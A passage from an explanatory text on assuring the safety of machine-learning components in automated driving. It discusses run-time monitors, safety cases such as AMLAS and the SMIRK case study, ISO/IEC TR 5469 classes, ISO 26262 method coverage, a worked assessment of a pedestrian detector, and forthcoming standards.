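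One objection to run-time monitoring is that, for some errors, a monitor good enough to judge the component could do the component's job. For example, to notice that the network has missed a pedestrian in good conditions, a monitor has to detect the pedestrian itself. It is then a second detector, and all the doubts about shared errors apply to it. ISO/IEC acknowledges a similar problem with limits, which can be so tight that the learned component imitates the limiter and adds no benefit.

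In other cases, judging is much easier than doing the job. Software can calculate whether a car can stop within the free distance without being able to drive through a busy junction, and a fog detector doesn't have to find the people in the fog.

A back-up can also be safe without being good enough to use all the time. Suppose the radar software brakes for a harmless object once in ten hours, which drivers wouldn't accept. If the monitor hands over to it for 1% of driving time, and harmless objects are no more common then, the radar software causes needless braking only once in 1,000 hours of driving. The learned component provides acceptable performance the rest of the time, so the conventional channel only has to be safe.

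## The safety case: joining the evidence into an argument

A car may have a good network, a monitor and a radar back-up, but safety engineers still have to show that together these make it safe enough. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses this common definition.

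### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car fails to brake for fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000". Evidence establishes a fact, for instance that the car passed 2,995 test encounters without a failure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the two. In this example, the argument is statistical: a car with a higher failure rate would rarely pass so many tests.

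An assumption is a claim the safety case relies on without proving it, such as that the test encounters resemble future ones. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, if every test pedestrian was an adult, the test record is still accurate, but it no longer supports a claim about pedestrians in general. Testing with children can address this defeater.

Engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence. They often draw the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that uses a different shape for each kind of element.

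A compliance checklist only records whether the developers took each prescribed step. They can truthfully tick "tested on held-out images" even if all the images come from the same street as the training data. In a safety case, they also have to explain why the test supports the claim, which gives a reviewer a reason to ask where the images came from. Checklists still help catch hazards that the developers forgot.

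### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for an ML component. Developers follow it alongside their normal work and assemble 34 items, including documents, data sets and the model itself. Each stage of the method ends with a written argument based on a reusable pattern.

| Stage | What the developers must produce, besides the argument |
|---|---|
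| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the system places on the ML component |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements, and the results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with a justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them and the results of checking them |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of development decisions and results on the internal test set |
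| 5. Verification | Results on a verification set that played no part in development, and a log of the tests |
| 6. Deployment | Results of testing the component inside the system, and a log of its erroneous behaviour |

A failure at one stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. If they find during verification that the network misses people at dusk, they may have to collect more data or change the requirement.

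The argument from the first stage includes an explicit assumption that the system's engineers gave the component the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave proving this to the safety case for the whole system. An AMLAS case for a detector could therefore be flawless even if, as in the Tempe crash, the rest of the software did not properly account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. AMLAS also sets no pass marks, so developers must justify their own.

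### SMIRK: a complete published case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They published the software, the data and the whole safety case, and warned against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The ODD was kept as simple as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, under an overhead sun and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

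A radar first finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a novelty detector checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few rules reject physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the object passes these checks.

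In this design the novelty detector can only prevent braking. Borg and colleagues added it because they considered needless emergency braking harder for the driver to control than a missed pedestrian, since the driver can still brake for the pedestrian. But if the detector rejects a real person, the system won't brake for them.

Borg and colleagues adapted most of their requirements from the crossing detector of Gauerhof and colleagues. They took the main accuracy figure, 93%, from an example that the AMLAS guidance gives only as an illustration. They checked in simulation that this figure worked for SMIRK, but they didn't derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions.

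**Data.** The simulator supplied eight human figures: six adults in casual or office clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure completed 616 scripted walks at different speeds, angles and distances, giving 4,928 scenarios. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to represent non-pedestrian objects. Gauerhof and colleagues had asked for a "sufficient" range of distances, whereas SMIRK's requirements specify all distances from 10 to 100 metres.

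The team trained the network on three of the adults and tested it internally on two others. Engineers who had not helped develop it then verified it on a woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker. This is a much better test than a random split of the images, because the network had never seen these figures.

The **novelty detector** is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It rebuilds familiar objects well, so a large difference between the picture and the copy suggests that the object is unfamiliar. The team first gave it whole images, but the background obscured the differences between pedestrians and other shapes, so they switched to using only the part inside the box around each object. Even then it was unreliable at close range, so they turned it off for objects within 10 metres.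 Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

**Test results.** The independent tests used 208,884 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
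| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row would be closer to 100% if the calculation left out images without a pedestrian. The network needed the novelty detector to meet the limit on false detections. Within 80 metres, the detector cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

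Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row of the table contradicts this. Under their requirement, at most 1% of five-image runs may have more than one miss. The complete component's rate was 2.3%, which passes only because the results use a limit of 3%.

The averages also hide a problem with one figure, the construction worker. The separate results for men, women and children show that he accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, all of them within 50 metres. The component missed him in more than 8% of the roughly 30,000 images of him at that range, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues examined the children separately as the most difficult group, but with the novelty detector on, the construction worker was harder to detect at this range.

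They then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes, and repeated them all with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. If the 50 pedestrian runs were a random sample of real demands, they would support a failure rate below about 6%.

The 25 scenarios were meant to cover every pair of test conditions, but they can't, because six pedestrian figures and five walking directions already make 30 pairs. Only one scenario has a pedestrian running straight towards the car. In that scenario the car started at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s. The test counted as a pass because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid a collision. With the half-second delay and the deceleration of 8 m/s² used earlier for the pedestrian network, the car would have slowed by about 5 m/s before the impact, so the result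 needed further investigation.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their simulator contains little besides the objects they placed in it, so the network learned little about what does not count as a pedestrian. They gave all people one radar signature and all shapes another, which may have affected the system tests. The complete component found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image. They also excluded deliberate attacks.

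### Burton's causal model

The results for the construction worker show that a safety case needs to explain why errors occur as well as how many there are. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces each failure through a chain:

1. A cause, such as a vague specification or missing training data, leaves a weakness in the model. Burton calls this weakness an insufficiency.
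2. A particular input, the triggering condition, exposes the weakness.
3. The model produces an error.
4. The rest of the ML system doesn't correct the error, and the result is an unsafe action, or failure.

SMIRK's autoencoder rebuilt the construction worker poorly in many of the test images and rejected him as unfamiliar, probably because the training data contained only three adults, none in work clothes. Such a rejection can stop a car from braking, although SMIRK did brake for him in all the system tests. Developers could test this explanation by adding people in varied clothing to the training data and, separately, adding more pictures of the same three adults. If it is right, only the first change should reduce the rejections.

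Burton's condition for acceptable safety is a probability:

*P*(the output meets its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ *AC*

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because nobody knows how often each input occurs on the road. Burton therefore combines four categories of evidence: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests of particular weaknesses, measures that catch errors during operation, and measures that improve the design. The aim is to make the remaining "leap of faith" as small as possible.

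Suppose a network misses 20 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, 12 because they are partly hidden and eight because of unusual clothing. A radar check catches 75% of the first group and half of the second, leaving three misses from the first and four from the second, or 0.7% of encounters. If the limit is 0.5%, the developers can work out from this breakdown, but not from the overall miss rate of 2%, that halving the clothing errors through better training data would be enough.

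Engineers assessing a run-time check have to count the correct detections it discards as well as the errors it catches. SMIRK's novelty detector removed 93% of the false detections within 80 metres, but that figure leaves out the correct detections it discarded. Burton's first category accounts for both by measuring failures of the ML system with its run-time checks included.

Burton blames slow progress on a gap between two research communities. Safety researchers have described the structure of a safety case without giving detailed criteria for the evidence. ML researchers have improved individual metrics but have not shown that the improvements reduce dangerous failures. Both communities can use the causal chain to judge whether a metric belongs in the case, which it does if it tracks a weakness that can lead to harm.

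### Safety cases for AI systems that change

The approach is harder to apply when developers can't predict what a system will do. Lee and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO identify three difficulties, mainly with generative models. Developers discover some capabilities only after training, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may update a model without the system owner's consent.

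A pedestrian detector has a narrower task and labelled test images, so the first two difficulties affect it less. Any manufacturer that depends on another company's model faces the third, so it needs a contract or technical control that prevents unannounced changes.

Lee and colleagues propose templates that combine different types of claim, argument and evidence, and apply them to an AI system that evaluates government tenders. One type of argument is comparative, used to show that the new system is no worse than an existing one. It's useful where nobody has defined an absolute standard, but it can be misleading if the existing system is unsafe. For example, if drivers hit too many people on a road, a braking system that performs no better than they do doesn't solve the problem.

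They also want developers to update the case as new test and monitoring results arrive, and to use separate tools to build it, check it and store approved versions. This would help people notice when evidence is out of date, but someone would still have to judge whether the new results support the old claims.

### UL 4600

AMLAS is voluntary guidance for one component, while UL 4600 is a standard that requires a safety case for an entire autonomous product. The first edition came out in 2020. Underwriters Laboratories quotes Philip Koopman, the autonomous-vehicle safety expert who worked with it on the text, describing the standard as requirements and lessons learned that inform the contents of a safety case. The current third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*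 (2023), this edition added examples for trucks, and companies show conformance through both self-assessment and independent assessment.

The standard doesn't prescribe a particular technology. It contains long lists of prompts, which are topics to consider when writing a safety case, and the writers should add their own. This combines the strengths of a checklist and an argument. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, so a company that has covered every prompt can't assume that its product is safe.

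UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to emergency braking in a car with a human driver, although engineers could still use its prompts. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with ISO 5083, another standard for automated driving, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough at higher levels of automation.

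### Objections and replies

People who write a safety case usually want approval for the product, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. One remedy is to have somebody else look for defeaters. SMIRK's separate test team protected the verification data from the developers, but it also accepted the 3% limit. Independent testing therefore doesn't replace a critical reading of the argument.

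Borg and colleagues also had reviewers inspect the requirements and data specifications separately before meeting. The team could then use the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained. If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

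Another objection is that nobody can reliably quantify confidence in a whole argument. Suppose the main claim depends on 20 steps, and a reviewer is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 82% sure that all 20 hold. Without independence, the figure could be as low as 80%.

Even a small doubt about the argument can raise the probability of failure well above a very low claimed rate. Suppose the argument supports one failure in 1,000 demands, but there is a 1% chance that a premise is false. If the assessor knows nothing about how the car would perform if the premise is false, they have to allow for it failing every time. The probability of failure could then be 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, 11 times the claimed rate.

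Defenders can reply that this worst case is too pessimistic, since a car that failed every time would not have passed any tests. Reviewers also don't need an exact total to see which step is weakest. Developers can support an important claim with two kinds of evidence, so that the claim still has support if one proves faulty, provided the two don't depend on the same assumption.

A well-written case can also hide a weak premise. A reader who sees 94.4% next to a limit of 93% may be reassured without asking where the 93% came from. But the structure of the case makes such a premise easier to find than it would be in a report of test results alone, because Borg and colleagues had to list each requirement and give its source.

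This defence depends on reviewers having enough time and independence. In 2026, the engineering firm Edge Case spent three months reviewing the safety case for Aurora's driverless trucks against UL 4600 and other guidance. It examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims, and concluded that the case was well structured and largely in line with industry practice. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says he did not influence the findings, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*.

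Sampling makes such a review practical, but it can miss a rare flaw. If five of 1,000 claims are seriously wrong and a reviewer checks 100 at random, there is a 59% chance that the sample will include none of the five. Reviewers can do better by first checking the claims that would invalidate the main argument if they were false, starting with the requirements and their numerical limits.

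## Assessing an ML method against a general safety standard

Without a standard, the reviewer of a safety case has to judge every requirement and limit on its merits. Where a standard applies, a committee has already set some of these, and the assessor checks whether the developer did what the standard requires. This makes assessments quicker and easier to compare, but a system that conforms to the standard may still be unsafe.

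### Conformity and safety

A product conforms to a standard if the product and the work that went into it meet every applicable requirement. It is safe if its risk is tolerable. A product can satisfy one of these conditions without the other. If a standard requires developers to review all their source code, the team behind the pedestrian network can do so perfectly and still sell a network that misses people under umbrellas. If the team lost all its test records, no assessor could find that the network conformed, even if it never missed anyone and so was safe in that respect.

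Standards assume that rigorous development makes the risk from software failures acceptable, an assumption Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle. With ML, unlike conventional software, developers can easily measure how often a network makes mistakes on test images, but they have little experience of how much safety a given amount of rigour brings.

### Technology classes and usage levels

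ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main attempt to fit AI into the general standard. As a technical report, it describes methods and sets no requirements. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes the report as guidance. The Indian edition is labelled "Indian Standard" but also sets no requirements. A supplier can say that it used the report's scheme, but a certificate of conformity to TR 5469 would be meaningless.

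The scheme grades AI on two scales. The technology class depends on how far known methods can show the required safety properties:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards aren't enough, and no known methods can make up the difference.

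Each element of a component is classified separately. The library that multiplies a network's matrices is in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. The class also depends on how engineers obtained the model's parameters. A simple formula with weights set by hand is in Class I, and a learned model can also be in Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training.

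Because the definition of Class II refers to the "necessary" risk reduction, the class also depends on the target. The same pedestrian network could be in Class II for a function that is allowed to fail on one demand in 20, and in Class III for one that is allowed to fail on one in 5,000. A supplier's claim to offer a "Class II network" is therefore incomplete unless it states the target.

The usage level describes the role of the AI. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

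| Level | Role | Example in or around the car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically | The pedestrian network, whose output can start the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A learned check that records a dirty lens for the next service |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A learned tool that draws boxes on the network's training images |
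| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | The same tool, used to develop the lens check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Learned cruise control, which changes how often the car needs emergency braking |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | A voice assistant on an isolated computer |

A diagnostic's level can change with its role, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. SMIRK's novelty detector belongs in A1 because it could stop the car from braking, although it looks like a diagnostic, which would suggest A2.

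The report then combines the scales in a table, which it offers as an example:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing standards | An "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A footnote restricts levels A1 to C to systems that learn only during development, but systems at level D may keep learning in service. At level D, the assessor mainly needs to know whether the separation works, which engineers can check by conventional means.

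The table has the same entry for Class II at all five levels from A1 to C, so a network that applies the brakes and a tool that helped to label its training images get the same instruction. According to the text, the appropriate set comes from existing standards plus the methods reviewed in its later clauses, and the effectiveness of those methods varies with the application and the usage level. The text doesn't state how much less evidence a lower level needs. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on the class and the level and still make very different demands.

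### The three-stage realization principle

To work out the requirements for Class II, the report divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing inputs to generate outputs. For the pedestrian network, the first stage is roughly the camera and image collection, the second is training, and the third is detection on the road. The stages supplement the development life cycle with a view of the system that follows the data.

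At each stage, engineers choose the desirable properties, break each one into topics, find methods for those topics and set criteria for accepting the results. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives an example for verifiability. The topic is how to assess a network's performance, and the method is to define a correct output and the range of inputs to test. The criteria apply to single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set. For emergency braking, sequences matter most because a demand on the brakes lasts for many images.

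The criteria must fit into an overall argument that the risk is acceptable under a rule that doesn't depend on the technology. One such rule is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Another requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

Annex B of the report applies the principle to a car's camera network and to a mobile robot that stops for obstacles. It places both networks at usage level A1 and in Class II. For the car, it lists seven properties, including robustness and diversity, and marks the stages where each one matters. The annex works through only one of the 12 resulting combinations of property and stage, showing how to specify the data and labels for training. In its example labelling policy, two people annotate each image independently and a third annotates a random 10% of the images.

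The annex then places the network in Class II on the grounds that suitable methods exist. Working through one combination out of 12 isn't enough to establish this, and the example contains no target failure rate. The robot example also works through only one of 12 combinations, with the remark that the same analysis applies to the others. Both examples are useful as templates, but a developer can't cite them as precedents for putting a camera network in Class II.

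### Reading the old technique tables for AI

IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, has tables of recommended techniques for each phase of development. Annex A of TR 5469 goes through these tables and comments on how each technique applies to AI. Its comments fall into five groups:

| Comment | Main techniques |
|---|---|
| Carries over | Functional, performance and probabilistic testing; failure analysis; configuration management; monitoring by a diverse channel |
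| Suits the supporting software, but hardly the model | Coding rules, choice of programming language, static analysis, structural coverage, limits on module size |
| Possible only in part | Formal proof, certified tools |
| Under review | AI for correcting faults, dynamic reconfiguration |
| Unsuitable | Stateless design |

About two thirds of the roughly 150 rows in the standard's tables carry over to ML. That share is a poor measure of how well the standard suits ML, because some techniques appear in several tables and the rows aren't equally important. Configuration management (keeping track of versions) works as well for a file of weights as for a program, but it can't make up for the loss of code inspection.

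**Techniques that carry over** sometimes need new content. For probabilistic testing, the annex adds that developers must define the target probability, the test set and a systematic specification of that set. For software changes, it recommends planning for events that could trigger them, such as anomalies in service, with a protocol for changing the model. The old table lets developers choose between revalidating the complete system and repeating selected tests, depending on the impact of the change. After retraining a network, they would usually have to revalidate the complete system, since any of the network's answers may have changed.

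Some of the annex's comments are too generous. One is that retrying a failed operation can help because slight changes in the input provide a kind of redundancy. That is true if electrical noise has spoiled one image, but a retry doesn't help with a miss that has a lasting cause, such as a dark coat.

**Techniques for the supporting software** are mostly designed for code written by a person. A rule against unstructured control flow makes sense for a C++ library but not for a list of weights. The annex applies structural coverage to the libraries and to the code that describes the model, and acknowledges that the result is less informative than for ordinary programs. The problem is worse than the annex suggests, because a single photograph can give full coverage of a network with random weights. An assessor who accepted 100% coverage as conformity would learn nothing about safety from it.

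For limits on module size, the annex suggests counting nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. But it sets no threshold, and size was a poor guide to difficulty in the 2026 verification competition.

**Partly possible techniques** include formal proof and certified tools. The annex considers formal proof hardly feasible for a whole AI application. Certified tools are difficult because developers usually train networks with general-purpose commercial or open-source software, such as TensorFlow, that was not built for safety work. The annex distinguishes this software from the tool that converts the finished model for use in the car, and gives TensorRT as an example of a certified converter. Certifying the converter helps with conversion errors, but the effects of a mistake in the training software would already be in the weights.

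The annex rejects only **stateless design** outright, and gives no reason. A component is stateless if its output depends only on the current input and not on earlier ones. This simplifies testing, because the order of the tests doesn't matter. A fixed network that examines each image separately is stateless. The rejection is reasonable for networks that remember previous images and for systems that keep learning, but it is wrong for the pedestrian network.

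### Can anyone trace learned behaviour?

The annex appears to contradict the body of the report on traceability. It lists forward traceability, from requirements to the design and tests, in nine rows and marks it as applicable without reservation in eight. But according to Clause 9.2, training data replace the individual statements of a specification, which makes individual aspects of the behaviour hard to trace.

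A note at the start of Annex A resolves much of the contradiction by limiting the annex to Class I elements. Developers can trace requirements through the libraries and the braking software as usual. But several rows also include comments on trained models, which are seldom in Class I, so a reader who goes straight to the tables could easily apply them too widely.

The ninth row makes a more careful argument, using the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians, where it is hard to define every possible case, such as a person in a wheelchair. It then cites standards for protective sensors that split person detection into smaller functions, in which a given number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace that kind of requirement whatever technology the sensor uses. This works for a network that measures distance, because engineers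 can check its output with a tape measure, but not for one that has to recognise a person, because no tolerance on a measurement defines a person.

The word "applicable" also covers both strong and weak cases. For example, a link from a requirement to a set of test images satisfies the row on design and tests, even though nothing links the requirement to the network's weights. An assessor should therefore record where each link ends, because a tick beside "traceability" doesn't show this.

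### Counting methods in ISO 26262

Salay and Czarnecki had already examined the car standard in 2018, in more detail for software than TR 5469 did for IEC 61508. They considered every software process requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which recommends 83 methods. Their 16 categories fit into four groups according to how the methods deal with faults:

| Group | Methods | Effect on faults |
|---|---|---|
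| Good practice in design and coding | 32 | Prevents them |
| Verification, such as inspection | 15 | Finds them, so that developers can repair them |
| Testing | 26 | Finds them, so that developers can repair them |
| Fault tolerance | 10 | Stops them from causing failures |

Salay and Czarnecki measured the effect of ML by giving each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it at a given ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. The score is the weight of the methods that still work divided by the total weight, averaged over the four ASILs. For example, if a group had three methods with weights of 2, 2 and 1, and only one of the heavier ones still worked, the score would be 2/5, or 40%.

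The pedestrian network lacks a complete specification, and nobody can interpret it. Salay and Czarnecki score these two problems only separately, but their scores limit how many methods developers can apply when both occur. At most 26% of verification methods remain usable (the score for software that nobody can interpret), and at most about 52% of testing methods (the score for software without a specification). These percentages don't measure how well the methods work, so structural coverage would still count as usable if software could calculate it.

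This is a worse result than Annex A's, where nearly every testing row still applies, mainly because the annex covers Class I elements, which developers can test against a specification. Without a specification, a tester can still run the network on any picture but may have no agreed answer to compare the result with. Labels supply that answer for the pictures in a test set, so label quality deserves as much of an assessor's attention as the test results.

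The scores also depend on judgements about whether each method works, and they classify each method only as usable or not. Salay and Czarnecki wrote in August 2018, and ISO replaced that edition of the standard that December, so the exact counts are out of date, but coding rules and manual inspection are still designed for programs that people can read.

Salay and Czarnecki propose filling the gaps without changing the structure of Part 6. Besides their partial specifications and data requirements, they want a fault-tolerant architecture and new requirements for the model itself. These would cover collecting and checking the data, choosing the type of model and its input features, training, testing and verification. Most of these steps, such as justifying a labelling policy or the choice between two types of network, have no counterpart in conventional programming.

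### A worked assessment of the pedestrian network

The emergency braking example shows how to assess a method against the general safety standard, though a car maker would normally use ISO 26262. All the figures in the developer's file are invented for the example.

**Setting the target.** Suppose a car is driven for 400 hours a year and has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours. That is about once every two and a half years, so the target is a failure rate per demand. At SIL 2, the braking function must fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. Braking for no reason is a separate hazard that can arise at any moment, and if it also needs SIL 2, it must occur less than once in a million hours.

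**Dividing up the component.** The libraries and the compiler are in Class I, and the developer has reviewed them under the existing software rules. The trained network is at level A1 because it can apply the brakes without human approval. It is provisionally in Class II until the rest of the assessment confirms this. The developer also used a learned tool, at level B1, to draw the first version of the boxes on the training images. If these boxes often leave out people's legs, the network will learn the same mistake, so the assessor needs a sample of the tool's boxes that people have checked.

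**Checking the test data.** The file reports 2,000 test encounters, in which the network failed to report the pedestrian in time on eight occasions. With eight failures, the tests support a failure rate below about 0.7% at 95% confidence, which is within the limit if the rest of the braking chain is reliable. Clause 9 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives four criteria for whether such test data are adequate, and each exposes a weakness here:

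1. The data should include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis. The analysis mentions people kneeling beside a car to change a tyre, but the test set has none.
2. They should cover all reasonable variations of each scenario. All the wheelchair users in the test set appear in daylight.
3. They should be numerous and diverse enough for each situation. Only 40 encounters involve wheelchair users, and the network missed four of them. The true miss rate for this group could be anywhere from 3% to 24%, all of it above the 1% limit.
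4. The results should be stable when the input changes in ways that people would consider unimportant. When the assessor asks for slightly darker copies of the same pictures, the network misses another 30 pedestrians.

The developer has recorded 500 hours of driving in which the network never triggered the brakes without cause. This supports a rate below one false alarm in 167 hours, but the target rate is about 6,000 times lower.

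**Following the three stages.** The remaining gaps are easier to find by stage:

| Stage | Evidence in the file | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Camera type; place, weather and time of day for each image | Images taken through a dirty or scratched lens |
| Knowledge induction | Labelling rules, two annotators per image, a log of training runs | A check for mistakes that both annotators make; an analysis of how each training step could go wrong |
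| Processing and outputs | Test encounters, recorded driving, reviewed libraries | Adequate results for wheelchair users and in poor light; calibration; tests of novelty detection; enough evidence on false braking |

TR 5469 uses a process failure modes and effects analysis (PFMEA) to provide the missing analysis of the training steps. For each step, engineers list what could go wrong, what effect it would have and how they would notice. For labelling, they might list that annotators leave out people who are sitting down. The ordinary test score wouldn't reveal this because the test labels have the same omission. A small set of images labelled by another team under different rules could expose the mistake.

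The libraries can conform to the existing software requirements. The assessor can't confirm Class II for the network, because the developer hasn't shown that known methods achieve the necessary risk reduction, particularly for false braking. The evidence doesn't show that the network is unsafe, but the wheelchair result is a known weakness that needs correcting, and retraining would make the 2,000 test encounters out of date.

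The developer could also change the network's role. Clause 9 mentions separating a hazard from the influence of the learned component, which effectively moves the component to level C. For instance, the network could sound a warning and leave emergency braking to conventional radar software. A false alarm would then be an annoyance, and a miss would deprive the driver of a few tenths of a second of warning. The radar would have to meet both targets alone, which is difficult if it brakes for harmless objects. The assessor would also have to check whether drivers start relying on the warning, because they might then pay less attention to the road and need emergency braking more often.

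### The successor to TR 5469 and the next IEC 61508

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series of technical specifications is meant to supply the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, a proposal that Britain's national standards body, BSI, put out for comment, says the work is needed because existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. The proposal also mentions that the project for ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, had drawn on TR 5469.

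The series has three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a new project in May 2024. A joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety is writing the second part, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for it. The comment period for the third part's committee draft closed on 10 April 2026 according to the IEC listing, or 11 April according to the ISO/IEC listing. The series was still in development in October 2026, so no product could yet conform to a finished version.

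The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440. A draft scope on BSI's website applies the standard to algorithms in "software technology class I", and to those in class II together with the additional requirements in TS 22440. The draft thus uses classes that TR 5469 introduced as an example to define the scope of the general safety standard. The draft sentence doesn't mention class III. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440 is complete, it will refer developers of class II components to requirements they can't yet use.

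The edition is close to completion. According to the IEC draft, national committees voted on the draft of the software part between February and May 2025. The IEC registered the final text of the hardware and system part on 29 May 2026. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the software part, and the IEC entry for the general part lists the same date. The 61508 Association gives early 2027 for publication, but this may be out of date because its timetable places the 2025 vote in early 2026.

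Several changes in the software part will affect ML even though they aren't specific to it. New requirements on regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change, suit networks that developers retrain. New requirements on offline support tools could cover the software that trains a network, since errors in that software can end up in the product. The committee has also moved traceability out of the separate phases and into one table for the whole life cycle. Some rows in Annex A of TR 5469 will no longer match the new edition, because the annex follows the 2010 tables.

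According to the list of changes, the edition has a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems", a phrase that could mislead ML developers. The corresponding annex in the 2025 draft covers systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a signalling system that reads a station's layout from a table, so the phrase doesn't necessarily refer to systems that learn from data.

### Adapting old standards or writing new ones

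The committees have so far chosen to adapt existing standards. TR 5469 considers it reasonable to start from the traditional safety life cycle and modify it for AI, and Egawa and Mariani report that it was written in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. The best argument for this approach is that most of a safety assessment has nothing to do with how a component works. A pedestrian's injuries don't depend on whether a programmer or a training run caused the error, so the hazard analysis and the safety target stay the same. The brakes, the radar and the supporting software need conventional standards anyway, and two sets of rules for one car would leave gaps where they meet.

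Adapting a general safety standard to ML also keeps ML developers answerable to people outside their field. A standard written mainly around current ML practice might accept a good test-set score as verification, because developers already produce such scores. IEC 61508 would still require them to derive a target from the hazard.

The case for new standards is that many old requirements lose their purpose when assessors apply them to a model. Structural coverage is the clearest example, but the problem also affects the SILs, because they link precautions to failure rates based on experience with conventional software. Replacing "lines of code" with "number of layers" in a requirement creates a precaution that this experience doesn't support. A new standard could drop such requirements and ask for direct evidence instead, such as measured failure rates for each driving scenario.

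But a new standard would have no more experience behind it than an adapted one, and the number of separate efforts can grow. In 2022 Egawa and Mariani listed six other published or planned documents on AI and safety, covering cars, aircraft and autonomous systems in general. A company that sold the same detector for cars and for warehouse robots could face different requirements for each.

Combining IEC 61508 with TS 22440 is a sensible compromise because it keeps the hazard analysis and the targets and adds requirements for the learned part. Its weak point is the step from meeting those requirements to a SIL. Until there is evidence for that step, an assessor shouldn't let a developer claim a failure rate for a trained network only because the team followed the prescribed methods. To collect such evidence, several teams could develop detectors for the same task, some with a proposed set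 of precautions and some without, and an independent group could compare the detectors' failure rates on encounters that none of the teams had seen.

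## Standards and rules for cars, aircraft, medical devices and machinery

No established link exists between the precautions taken in developing an ML component and its failure rate, and each industry handles this gap differently. Aviation authorities keep ML components out of the most critical functions, while car standards leave each manufacturer to argue that its component is safe enough. Medical regulators rely mainly on results from patient data, and EU law requires an outside assessor to check certain safety functions in machinery that use machine learning. Some of these rules are law, while others are voluntary standards that bind a company only if a regulator or customer demands them.

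### Cars: three documents for one network

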